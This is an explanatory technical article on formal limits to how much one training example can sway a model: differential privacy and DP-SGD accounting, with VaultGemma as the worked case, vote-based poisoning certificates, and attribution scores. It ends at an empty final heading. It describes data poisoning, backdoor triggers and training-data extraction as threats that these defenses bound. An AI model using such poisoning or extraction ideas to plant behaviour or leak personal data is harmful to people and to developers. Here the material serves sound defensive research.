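# Formal guarantees that no single training example dominates a model's behavior

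## What a claim of bounded influence says

In machine learning, a bound on influence limits how far any single piece of training data can change what a trained model does. Developers may train a large language model on billions of documents, mostly from the web, and people read only a tiny fraction of them. A developer may still want to promise that no single document, record or contributor determined how the model behaves, and a customer, regulator or court may have to judge that promise.

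Three families of methods are relevant to claims of bounded influence. Differential privacy is a property of training procedures that use random noise to hide what any one example contributed. A poisoning certificate is a proof that a given output would stay the same under a limited number of changes to the training data. Data attribution estimates how much each example contributed to a given behavior. In all three, a training example is whatever the method counts as one unit of training data, such as a document, a fixed-length stretch of text or a labelled image.

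### A document that matters for one question

OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 40 GB of text from web pages. The model's loss, the usual measure of prediction error, was only about 10% lower on those pages than on text it had not seen, so on average it had memorized hardly any of them. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, still got it to print one person's name, email address, phone number, fax number and street address. The person had posted these details as contact information for a software project, and they appeared in only a few training documents. The team checked 1,800 candidate outputs and found that 604 were verbatim training text. These included the usernames of six people in a chat that appeared in only one document.

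This is memorization, a model's ability to reproduce training text because that text was in its training data. GPT-2 also completes a San Francisco street address with a correct zip code, but countless pages contain that zip code and no single one of them is responsible. Suppose instead that only one page had carried the phone number. Deleting that page from a collection of billions would leave the model's average performance unchanged, but the model could no longer produce the number. Average performance therefore cannot show whether any single document dominates the model's behavior.

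Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre...*, describes a man who receives calls from customers of cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies because Gemini and ChatGPT mistakenly gave them his number. Gizmodo (2026) describes training data as the assumed source of the personal details in such cases. Confirming that assumption requires knowing what the same chatbot would have answered if it had been trained without the suspected page.

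### With the example and without it

That comparison has a name. The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the change in a model's behavior when the developer retrains it without that example. Write A for the training procedure, D for the training set, z for the example and φ for the behavior of interest, such as the probability of printing a certain number. The effect is then

φ(A(D)) − φ(A(D without z)).

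But training involves chance. Random numbers set the model's starting weights and the order of the data, so A(D) is a draw from a distribution of models. Two runs can differ a great deal even when no example has been removed.

One remedy is to fix the random numbers. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, did this with 32 small GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters each. Runs with the same random seed were identical bit for bit until step 200 of 9,536, when the researchers replaced one of the batch's 256 rows with a row containing a 194-token passage (a token is a word or part of a word). Fifty steps later, models that had seen a passage predicted it better than models that had seen a different one, by about 0.04 nats per token, or roughly 4% more probability for each token. The gap appeared for all eight seeds, but Speck and Shepard could no longer detect it by the end of training.

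At the end of training, the distance between the weights of a model with an inserted row and those of its unaltered twin was 44% of the distance between two models with different seeds. So the row had moved the weights a long way, even though the passage test found no trace of its content. The experiment covered only one small model size and one early insertion, and the test could have missed a small remaining effect. It is still a rare case of measuring the effect of one example instead of estimating it.

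Another remedy is to average over many models trained on different random samples of the data. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. They scored each document by how much more often models trained on it predicted its next token correctly than models that had not seen it. One news report in capital letters scored 0.65, a gap of 65 percentage points. A templated notice about stock options, with many near-copies in the data, scored 0.04. Each model went over its data 60 times, far more than is usual in large-scale training, so the scores are more useful as an illustration of the measure than as a prediction of how a large model would behave.

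Differential privacy compares the entire distribution of models, rather than an average, between two neighboring training sets. Two training sets are neighbors if adding, removing, blanking or replacing one unit turns one into the other.

If an example can be replaced, and not only removed, the new one may be hostile. Poisoning is placing or altering training examples to change what the model does. A backdoor is behavior planted this way that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lane-detection system that misreads lane markings whenever it sees a traffic cone. A defense against poisoning has to cover text that nobody has written yet, and removing a developer's existing documents one by one cannot show what the worst possible document would have done.

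### The differential privacy bound in numbers

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, give the definition in a form that suits machine learning. Treat training as a random function M that takes a dataset and returns a model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighboring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

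S can be any outcome, such as "all models that answer this question with that phone number". Changing one unit can raise the probability of that outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give a tighter bound, and developers choose a tiny δ.

The privacy reading is about an attacker's odds. *Ted is writing things*, a blog with a series on differential privacy, describes an attacker who knows the whole database except whether one target is in it. Leaving δ aside, seeing the result can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε, which is 7.4 at ε = 2. An attacker who began with even odds that a record was used could then reach at most 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%, and one who began at 1% could reach about 7%. At ε = 0.1, even odds could rise only to 52.5%. The limit is very weak at ε = 8, where even odds could rise to 99.97%.

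For the phone number, the bound at ε = 2 is strong enough to prevent extraction in practice. Suppose the number appears in only one training unit, and a model trained without that unit would produce the right ten digits only by luck, one time in ten billion. With δ at 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, training on that unit can raise the chance to at most about 8.5 in ten billion.

For an outcome that was already likely, the same bound is weak. Suppose that without a certain review, half of all possible training runs would produce a model that recommends a certain product. Under the bound, adding the review can shrink the share of runs that do not recommend it by a factor of at most 7.4, from 50% to just under 7%, so the share that do could rise to 93%. These figures are limits, and a typical document will have far less effect, but differential privacy does not rule out a single document tipping a close decision.

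### Certificates and scores

A poisoning certificate is a proof that a given output stays the same no matter which training examples someone changes, as long as they change no more than a stated number, called the certified radius. Certification, as Sosnin and colleagues use the term, is sound but incomplete, meaning that every certified output is stable but some stable outputs may not be certified.

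An attribution score usually approximates the leave-one-out effect of one training example on one behavior of a trained model, without retraining. The score is an estimate, not a proof, because neural networks usually violate the assumptions behind the standard formula (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026, *Under the Influence*).

| | Differential privacy | Poisoning certificate | Attribution score |
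|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits or estimates | The change in probability of any training outcome (limit) | Whether a given output changes at all (limit) | The size of the leave-one-out effect (estimate, no limit) |
| Which examples | Every possible example, in every possible dataset | Any example in the actual training set, and anything an attacker could put there | The examples actually in the training set |
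| Which outputs | All of them at once, and the weights too | One tested input at a time | One chosen behavior, often the loss on a given text |
| How many changes at once | One, with a weaker bound for more | Any number up to the certified radius | Usually one |
| Proof or estimate | Proof about the training procedure | Proof about that output | Estimate |

The mismatch between the columns goes back to attribution's origins in robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot ruin. A single extreme value can change an average by any amount but barely moves a median. In 1974 Frank Hampel introduced the influence function to describe this sensitivity. It measures how an estimate responds to a very small change in the weight of one observation. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. It has been a diagnostic tool from the start, and it describes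 the data at hand.

Differential privacy began with databases. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), Dwork, McSherry and colleagues considered a trusted server that holds sensitive records and answers numerical queries. The server adds random noise to each true answer. The designer sets the amount of noise according to the query's sensitivity, which is how much one record could change the answer. The bound covers every dataset and every outcome because the people in the database cannot know who will attack them or what an attacker will already know.

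Others then noticed that a bound written for privacy also limits data poisoning. A 2017 blog post, *Differential privacy and data poisoning*, gave the example of an attacker with a single account who might rate every film but one badly, and explained that a differentially private recommender would limit the effect. It also noted that the protection weakens as the attacker gains accounts. Ma and colleagues proved a version for machine learning. They score an attack with a number that is never negative and that falls as the attack gets closer to its aim. If training is differentially private with δ = 0, changing one example cannot bring the expected score below e^−ε times its original value, or about 14% of it at ε = 2. Sosnin and colleagues instead built certificates against poisoning on earlier methods for proving that small changes to a trained model's input cannot change its output. They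 treat poisoning, the removal of data and differential privacy as versions of one problem.

### What a claim has to fix

"No document matters much" is not yet something that anyone could check. Whoever makes the claim has to settle six things.

- The unit. Google's VaultGemma Team (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a language model with a billion parameters, and their unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document fills several sequences. The team also sampled some documents up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate units. The bound for a whole document, or for everything one person wrote, is therefore weaker than the headline figure.
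- The kind of change. The VaultGemma guarantee concerns blanking a sequence. Replacing a sequence with a hostile one amounts to two such steps, so a bound of ε = 2 for blanking supports only about ε = 4 for replacement.
- The behavior, and when someone measures it. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted Wikipedia passages into the training data of a model with 8 billion parameters. Four copies were enough to lower the model's loss on a passage detectably, but a test of whether the model reproduced the text showed a difference only from 16 copies. In smaller models, they also found that texts inserted only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, whereas texts inserted in the last quarter stuck.
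- The size that counts as dominating. This could be a factor of 7.4 in probability, a changed answer or a shift of 0.01 nats in loss. The mathematics does not supply the threshold, and a privacy officer and a security engineer will have good reasons to choose differently.
- The number of changes. If a text has many near-copies in the data, the effect of removing any one of them shrinks, as *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) explains. A small leave-one-out effect is then compatible with the text as a whole deciding the answer.
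- The training stages. Developers often apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training on special data. The VaultGemma Team warn that by then the model may already have memorized personal details from pretraining, the first and much larger stage, and private fine-tuning does not erase them.

Once these are settled, the vague sentence can become at least three different claims. The first claim below has the form of the VaultGemma guarantee, and the figures in the other two are invented for illustration.

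1. Blanking any one 1,024-token sequence changes the probability of any outcome of pretraining by a factor of at most 7.4, plus 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.
2. For 870 of these 1,000 test questions, the model's answer would have been the same whichever single document someone had added, removed or rewritten before training.
3. By our estimate, retraining without any one document would change the model's loss on each of these 1,000 questions by less than 0.01 nats.

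None of these claims implies another. The privacy claim covers the question about the phone number even if nobody thought of asking it, but one sequence could still change a close decision. The certificate rules out such changes on 870 questions, but not on others a user might ask. It also concerns only the final answer, so the model's confidence could still shift enough to reveal that a document was in the training set. The attribution claim is usually the easiest to obtain for an existing model because it requires no change to training. It could be accurate even if the model recites a stranger's phone number, as long as that question was not among the thousand.

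## Training with differential privacy

The VaultGemma guarantee comes from a change to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary method for training neural networks. At each step of SGD, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, showing how to adjust the parameters to predict that example better. The program averages the gradients, moves the parameters a little in that direction and takes the next batch. SGD does not limit the size of a gradient, so one strange document can change the model much more than an ordinary one.

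DP-SGD, the differentially private version, limits that pull and then adds random noise. Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google published the standard form in 2016. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, describe it in steps that a developer can follow:

1. Draw a batch at random. Each example enters with the same small probability q, independently of all other examples and all other steps. This is Poisson sampling.
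2. Compute the gradient g of each example in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by replacing g with g · min{1, C/‖g‖}, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. A long gradient shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, and a short one stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
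5. Divide by the intended batch size and update the model, using any standard optimizer.
6. Repeat for T steps, and calculate the total privacy loss from q, σ and T.

### Why one example cannot push far

Clipping limits the length of each example's gradient to C, so including an example changes the sum of gradients by at most C in length, whatever the example contains. This holds even for a page written to do as much damage as possible, which is why the guarantee also covers text that nobody has written yet.

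Adding noise to the sum of clipped gradients hides the influence each example still has after clipping. Suppose an attacker knows every other example in the batch and sees the noisy sum. After subtracting the other examples' gradients, the attacker has either noise alone or noise plus the target's clipped gradient. Only the noise along that gradient's direction helps hide it. The gradient's norm is at most C and the noise in that direction has standard deviation σC, so C cancels out of their ratio and σ alone determines how well one step hides an example.

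An attacker who guesses whether a target example was in the training data can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a claim that the example was there when it was not, and a miss is the reverse. The attacker can make one error less often by accepting more of the other. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) uses f-DP, a version of differential privacy based on this trade-off. The function f(α) is the lowest miss rate that any attacker can reach with a false-alarm rate of at most α. Blind guessing gives f(α) = 1 − α, and a curve close to that line means that the attacker learns almost nothing.

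For a single noisy sum in which the target would certainly take part, the curve is

f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − 1/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At VaultGemma's σ of 0.614, an attacker who accepts 5% false alarms would detect the target 49% of the time. Noise at this level would be poor protection if it were the only protection.

Random sampling provides the rest of the protection, because the attacker does not know which steps used the target, and nearly all of them did not. With a sampling probability of about 1 in 24,500, the figure derived below for VaultGemma, the same attacker looking at one step would detect the target 5.002% of the time, barely better than a blind guess. Researchers call this effect privacy amplification by subsampling, and it works only as long as the attacker cannot learn which examples were sampled at each step.

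An (ε, δ) guarantee limits how reliably an attacker can tell whether a target example was in the training data. Under the formula in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), if ε = 2 and δ is tiny, an attacker with a 1% false-alarm rate can detect the target at most 7.4% of the time, and one with a 5% rate at most 37%. An (ε, δ) pair only sets a few straight lines that the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate cannot cross. The full curve is more informative, because two training runs with the same ε and δ can have different curves.

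### Adding up the loss

Training takes thousands of steps, and each one reveals a little about the training data. The privacy loss of a step is the logarithm of the ratio of the observed update's probability if a given example was in the data to its probability if the example was not. These losses add up, but because each is random and some are negative, adding the worst case of every step would greatly overstate the total. Software called a privacy accountant instead computes the distribution of the sum and uses it to find ε for a chosen δ.

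Privacy accountants differ in how tightly they bound ε. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) gives bounds for a run of 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. An accountant based on Rényi divergences, a slightly cruder summary of the losses, gave ε below 3.43, while one that tracks the full distribution of losses gave ε below 1.96. Both bounds are correct for the same training run, so a lower ε in a newer paper may reflect a tighter calculation and no additional noise.

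An example also affects training indirectly, because changing the model at one step changes every later gradient, including those of other examples. The accountant covers this by treating every noisy update as public. Given the updates so far, the current model is the same with or without the example, so the only difference at the next step is the example's own clipped gradient. Real users see at most the final model, but Chua and colleagues cite a proof that keeping the intermediate models secret does not in general improve the bound under Poisson sampling.

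### VaultGemma's settings

VaultGemma's developers used DP-SGD for all of pretraining. The technical report gives most of the values needed for privacy accounting, but not the number of training sequences. The 13 trillion tokens in the mixture give a rough estimate of that number, if the sequences were full and that total already includes repeated documents.

| Quantity | Value | Stated or derived |
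|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 100,000 | Stated |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences | Stated |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 | Stated |
| Guarantee | ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Stated |
| Sequences in the data | About 12.7 billion | Derived: 13 trillion ÷ 1,024 |
| Sampling probability per step | About 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Derived: 517,989 ÷ 12.7 billion |
| Passes over the data | About 4.1 | Derived: 100,000 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

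Four passes is an average. With these numbers, Poisson sampling would never select about 1.7% of the sequences, or more than 200 million, and would select just under 1% ten times or more. The guarantee is the same for every sequence because it averages over the random selection, whose outcome no outsider can see.

Chua and colleagues also give a formula for training in a fixed, known order. Four such passes with VaultGemma's noise would give an ε of about 25 at the same δ, and a bound of e²⁵ on a ratio of probabilities has no practical meaning. Nearly all of the reduction in ε from 25 to 2 depends on sampling the examples correctly at random and keeping the sample secret.

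Training needs such large batches because the noise is large. With the same figures and a billion parameters, the noise vector is about 19,000 times as long as one clipped gradient, but the sum of half a million gradients can still outweigh it in directions where many examples agree. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the noise multiplier mostly governs privacy, while the noise divided by the batch size better predicts how well the model learns. Lowering σ would also help the model learn, but Ertan and van Dijk prove that below a certain level, substantial worst-case leakage is unavoidable.

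The reported ε can represent a weaker guarantee than a reader expects, depending on the privacy unit, the kind of change to the dataset, the sampler and the training stage.

### What counts as one example

In the VaultGemma model card, Google says the guarantee limits what outputs can reveal about "any single training example". The card does not explain that an example is a 1,024-token sequence. The team packed documents into these fixed-length sequences, so one example may hold several short documents.

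The bound for a short post also covers everything else in its sequence, including other people's posts. A long document gets a weaker guarantee because it spans several sequences. A report of 10,000 tokens fills about ten, and the general rule for groups multiplies ε by that number, which raises ε from 2 to 20 and the factor from 7.4 to about 485 million. If the report was also among the documents that the team sampled seven times, it occupies about 70 sequences. The general rule gives a looser bound than necessary, and *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (2025) points to open-source software that computes a tight figure for a group of known size. The VaultGemma team published only the figure for a single sequence.

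The unit of protection can be still larger: a person. *Differentially Private Learning of Markov Chains* (2026) notes that protecting each message in a conversation separately may leave patterns across the whole conversation exposed. To protect each person, a developer can keep only one of their texts or treat all of their texts as one unit. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) describes the second approach, in which the training program samples people instead of texts and clips one combined gradient per person. Both approaches require the developer to know who wrote each text. A company training on its own users' messages can get this from account records, but scraped web pages often don't reliably identify their authors.

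Even protecting each person's data does not protect every secret, because the same secret may appear in several people's texts. If five friends each mention a sixth person's address, removing any one friend's messages leaves four copies. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, discusses a proposal to make the secret the unit of protection. The guide also warns that packing can change the meaning of the unit without anyone noticing. McKenna and colleagues avoid the difficulty in their experiments by assuming that each person contributes exactly one sequence. This assumption is reasonable for studying compute budgets, but it fits few real text collections.

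### Adding, removing and replacing

Most software for DP-SGD computes ε for adding or removing one record. VaultGemma's accounting uses blanking, which replaces a sequence with an empty one whose gradient is zero. The two guarantees are equivalent, and both limit how well an attacker can tell whether a record was used.

The sensitive fact is often what a record contains rather than whether it is in the training data. If a hospital trains a model on the records of all its patients, everyone knows that a given patient is included, but the diagnosis is private. The relevant comparison is then between training on a record with one diagnosis and training on the same record with another. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) shows that privacy figures based on adding or removing a whole record overstate the protection in such cases.

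The reason is that blanking an example moves the sum of gradients in a single step by at most C, while replacing it can move the sum by 2C, by swapping a gradient of length C for an opposite one of the same length. The noise is the same in both cases. The general rule that doubles VaultGemma's ε for replacement also multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε, which brings it to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Pradhan and colleagues recommend computing the replacement figure directly from σ, q and T, because this usually gives a better bound.

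They also tested whether the gap matters in practice. They fine-tuned the last layer of an image model on 500 pictures in thousands of runs, half with a target record and half with a replacement chosen to differ from it as much as possible. Their attack distinguished the two more reliably than the add/remove bound allows, but never more reliably than the replacement bound allows. When they trained a small network from scratch on 50,000 records, swapping one input no longer exceeded the add/remove bound, and only direct tampering with the gradients did. The attacks also weakened as the sampling probability fell. The practical danger is therefore greatest in fine-tuning on small datasets, where each record is sampled often and where companies tend to use their most sensitive data.

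An attacker who poisons a crawl by adding a new page makes one add/remove change, but one who edits a page the crawler would have collected anyway makes a replacement, so the larger ε applies.

### Shuffled batches with borrowed figures

Poisson sampling is inconvenient because it needs random access to a dataset that may not fit in memory, and it produces batches of varying size, while much machine-learning software and hardware works best with fixed sizes. Most implementations therefore shuffle the data and split it into equal batches. Many of their developers then report the ε that Poisson sampling would have given. Abadi and colleagues did the same in 2016 and disclosed it as a way to simplify the analysis.

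Chua and colleagues calculated that using shuffling instead of Poisson sampling can weaken the privacy guarantee, though the difference had looked harmless for years. In the run described above, with σ = 0.5 and a single pass over the data, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling, above 10.99 with shuffling, and 10.997 with a fixed order, so shuffling adds almost no protection over a fixed order in that setting. With more noise, at σ = 1.3, ε is small for both Poisson sampling and shuffling, but it is still at least eight times as large with shuffling (above 0.26, against below 0.031).

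In their worst case, every ordinary example pushes the model by −1 and the target pushes by +1. With equal batches of b examples, every batch without the target sums to −b. The batch with the target stands out even if the developer has blanked the target, because it has one fewer −1. The attacker can therefore use the other batches to locate the target, and the draw is no longer secret. Under Poisson sampling, each example enters independently, so the batches without the target contain no clue about where it went.

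Real training data is rarely so neat, and the gap between actual leakage and the reported figure depends on the setting. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) measured leakage of up to four times the reported figure, mostly with small batches and powerful attackers. For very large ε the ranking reverses, and Poisson sampling needs more noise than shuffling seems to need. But a developer who reports a Poisson figure for shuffled data has not proved that figure, even if the leak is small. There is also little reason to take the risk, since Chua and colleagues found that models trained with the two samplers at the same noise level performed about equally well on an advertising dataset of 46 million examples.

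VaultGemma's developers used a compromise from that same work, truncated Poisson sampling. The program draws a random batch, pads it with blanks if it is too small, and drops examples at random if it is too large. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026) explain in *Counting on Dummies* that when a batch is full, removing one example lets another take its place, so the sum can shift by two gradients instead of one. This hardly matters for VaultGemma, because the hardware settings imply room for 524,288 sequences per batch (2,048 chips, four sequences per chip at a time, 64 rounds), nearly nine standard deviations above the expected batch size. By the bound in *Scalable DP-SGD*, the chance of an overflow at any point in training adds roughly 10⁻¹² to δ, about 1% of the stated value.

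Batch sizes must also stay secret. This is easy for a company that trains on its own machines but harder in federated training, where many devices send updates and the server can count them. Feldman and colleagues propose adding a random number of empty contributions to each batch. In their tests, the additional privacy loss from revealing the padded count was below 1% once the average number of empty contributions matched the normal variation in batch size.

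Random allocation may eventually replace both shuffling and Poisson sampling. In this method, each example takes part in a fixed number of steps, which the program picks at random for each example separately. Batch sizes then vary little, and the privacy loss can be calculated exactly, unlike with shuffling. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) aims to speed up that calculation. As with shuffling, there is a temptation to borrow the figures for Poisson sampling. Che and Xu (2026), in *Privacy Amplification Without Independence*, prove that this is valid in certain Rényi calculations but unsound for accountants that track the full privacy loss distribution, the type Google used for VaultGemma.

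Some programs make a smaller error in step 5 of the algorithm. They divide the noisy sum by the actual number of examples in the batch, or by a figure computed from the exact size of the dataset. Adding one example then slightly shrinks the noise in every coordinate, and an attacker can measure the difference across many parameters. Wang and colleagues found such divisions in successive versions of Opacus, Meta's open-source library for DP-SGD, and showed that the true guarantee can be weaker than the reported one. Developers can avoid the problem by fixing the divisor in advance, without looking at the data.

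### Which stage of training

DP-SGD starts from some initial set of weights, which the privacy accountant treats as given. In pretraining these weights are random, so the calculation omits no training data. In fine-tuning they come from pretraining, and the calculation ignores how they were produced, so private fine-tuning leaves the pretraining data unprotected. A hospital that fine-tunes an ordinary language model with ε = 1 has a sound guarantee for its patients' records but none for the people whose web pages were in the pretraining data. *VaultGemma* considers the risk greater for models with public weights, which attackers can examine directly, and warns that calling such a model private creates a false sense of security.

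Anything later computed from a differentially private model has the same privacy bound for the original training data, as long as the computation doesn't use that data again. If a company fine-tunes VaultGemma on its own documents by ordinary methods, the guarantee still holds for the pretraining sequences, but it doesn't cover the company's documents.

Even in pretraining, VaultGemma's guarantee does not cover the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Google built this tokenizer for earlier models without differential privacy, and its vocabulary has about 256,000 entries. A list of common word fragments is unlikely to expose anyone, but anyone making a claim about the whole system would have to mention it.

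### Losses for individual examples

Standard privacy accounting treats every example as if its gradient had the maximum length, the clipping limit C, at every step in which it takes part. Most examples don't reach C at every step, because their gradients shrink once the model predicts them well. A gradient of length C/10 moves the sum a tenth as far as one of length C. Individual privacy accounting uses the actual lengths to compute a separate ε for each example.

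In *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022) calculated a separate ε for each training image in several datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, the values ranged from 1.0 to 7.8, and about 35% of the images reached the worst case. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that models learn easily, only about 3% did, and half of the images had an ε below 0.44. The standard worst-case figure therefore greatly overstates how much most of the digit images could have affected the model.

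Examples that the model fits poorly tend to have the weakest protection. Yu and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between an example's ε and the logarithm of its final loss. Cats, which the CIFAR-10 model recognized worst, had an average ε 44% higher than cars, which it recognized best. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) summarizes related work in which records with similar neighbors have tighter bounds than isolated ones. This limits how much per-example bounds can support a claim that no single example dominates, because the tighter bounds apply to ordinary examples, which few people worried about, while the bound for an unusual document stays close to the worst case.

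The individual ε values from Yu and colleagues also hold only for the sequence of models produced in one training run, so the same picture could get a different value in another run. Standard differential privacy covers every model that training might have produced, and that guarantee still applies.

The calculation needs every example's gradient at every step, including examples outside the batch. Yu and colleagues instead recomputed the gradient lengths up to three times per pass over the data. Even recomputing them every second pass gave estimates that correlated above 0.99 with the exact values. For VaultGemma, recomputing them once would still require gradients for all 12.7 billion sequences, about as many as in a full pass of training.

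Publishing an individual ε is the harder problem, because its value depends on the private data. A high ε reveals that the record was hard for the model to learn and is therefore probably unusual. Feldman and Zrnic point out in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Renyi Filter* (2020) that a bound on one person's privacy loss is therefore not by itself a formal privacy guarantee. They instead use the individual losses inside the training program. Each example takes part until its own losses have used up a fixed budget, so easy examples can contribute for longer, and the published guarantee is the same for everyone.

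Yu and colleagues suggest two ways to release the bounds for individual examples. A developer can tell each person only their own bound, which doesn't reduce anyone else's privacy, or publish averages and percentiles with a little noise added. For MNIST, the noisy median was 0.436 and the true median was 0.431, with an additional privacy loss of ε = 0.1. An outside reviewer could learn from the median that half of the examples had a bound below some number, but not whether a particular document was among them.

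## Certifying outputs against a limited number of changed examples

Differential privacy still allows one example to change a close decision, but a poisoning certificate rules this out for a given output. Researchers mainly obtain these certificates either by building a system in which each example can affect only a small part, or by following one training run and bounding every model it could have produced if some examples had been changed.

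### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The standard method of the first kind comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. It has three steps:

1. Compute a hash of each training example, a number that depends only on the example itself, and use it to assign the example to one of many shards.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Give a new input to all the models and return the answer with the most votes, breaking ties by a fixed rule.

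An example's hash must not depend on the rest of the dataset. If a program assigned examples to shards by their order in a list, adding one at the top would move all the others into different shards and change every model. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided by the number of shards and used the remainder to choose the shard. They also sorted the examples within each shard and fixed the random seeds, so that retraining on an unchanged shard gives an identical model.

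Adding or removing one example changes one shard, so it changes at most one model and one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, which shrinks the gap between them by two. After k changes the gap has shrunk by at most 2k, so an answer that led by at least 2k + 1 votes is still ahead. This proof holds regardless of what the changed examples contain, how the models work or what the attacker knows.

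Suppose 1,000 models give 620 votes to one answer and 240 to the next. The gap is 380, which exceeds 2 × 189 + 1 = 379, so the certificate holds for 189 changes. After the worst 189 changes, the vote would be 431 to 429. One more change could produce a tie at 430, and the tie-breaking rule would then decide the answer.

Rewriting a document counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one shard and the new version may enter another. The same certificate therefore covers 189 added documents but only 94 rewritten ones. The developer can also certify against changes to whole websites by hashing each site's name instead of the page text, which would put all of a site's pages in one shard.

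These certificates don't require clean training data. If an attacker has already added 100 documents, the clean dataset is 100 removals away from the one the developer used. An output with a certified radius of 189 would therefore have been the same if the developer had trained on the clean dataset.

### Results on images

Levine and Feizi tested the method on the 60,000 digits of MNIST, split into 3,000 shards of about 20 images each. The vote was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 49.5% for a single model. For half of the test images, the vote was correct and would provably stay correct after up to 509 training images were added or removed. On CIFAR-10, split into 50 shards, the vote was right 70.2% of the time, and for half of the test images it would provably stay correct after up to nine such changes.

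The gap cannot exceed the number of shards, so the certified radius cannot exceed half that number. Adding shards raises this limit but leaves each model with less training data. When Levine and Feizi split CIFAR-10 into 250 shards, the median radius fell from nine to five. With 1,000 shards, the vote was wrong on more than half of the test images.

Certificates get much larger under the assumption that the attacker can change labels but not images. Every model can then learn from all the images, and only the labels need to be split among the models. In this version, half of the CIFAR-10 test images had certificates against 392 changed labels, and accuracy was 89.0%.

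Two later lines of work refined the voting. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) lets the training sets of different models overlap. It cuts the data into smaller pieces, gives each piece to d models, and trains d times as many models. One example still affects the same share of the votes, but the models it affects usually disagree. Suppose d is four, and the four models that share an example vote cat, cat, dog and bird. If an attacker turns all four votes into dog, cat's lead over dog shrinks by two for each cat vote, by one for the bird vote and by nothing for the dog vote. The total is five, while the original proof would have to assume eight. The share of test images with a certificate at a given number of changes rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on a set of German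 traffic signs.

The other line of work uses random subsets of the data, often with noise added to the examples, and derives a certificate from how stable the average vote is. These certificates usually hold only with high probability, because nobody can train on every possible subset. But they can describe an attacker in more detail. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) sets separate limits on the number of changed examples, the size of each change to an image or its label, and the size of a trigger in the test input. The framework covers only classifiers.

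### How much better a defense could be

A certified radius of nine in a dataset of 50,000 seems small, but the limit may lie in the problem rather than the method. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to get an input right, no defense trained on N examples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor, and still get that input right. If N/n examples are poisoned, a random draw of n examples contains one poisoned example on average, so a draw large enough to learn from will often include poisoned data.

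They proved this in simplified settings. In one, the learner can already sort inputs perfectly into k groups and only has to learn each group's name. It needs on the order of k examples, and poisoning about 1/k of the training examples defeats every defense. In another, the learner can only memorize m unrelated inputs, and the same relation holds with m in place of k. They also proved it for classes that form round, overlapping clouds of points. It is still a conjecture for real images and text.

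If it is true, voting is close to the best possible. A developer can split N examples into N/n shards of n examples each. Each model then has just enough data to be right by a steady margin, so the expected vote gap is a fixed fraction of N/n. Larger certificates would require models that learn from less data. Wang and his co-authors tested this by training the same kind of network with better data augmentation, which creates altered copies of each image. At similar accuracy, the number of changes they could certify roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on traffic signs.

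The same reasoning limits any certificate for rare facts. If only one page contains a certain phone number, changing that page must change the answer of any system that learned the number from it. In a voting ensemble, only one model would have trained on the page. The others would outvote it, so the ensemble's answer would stay the same if the page changed, but it would not give the number.

### Certificates for generated text

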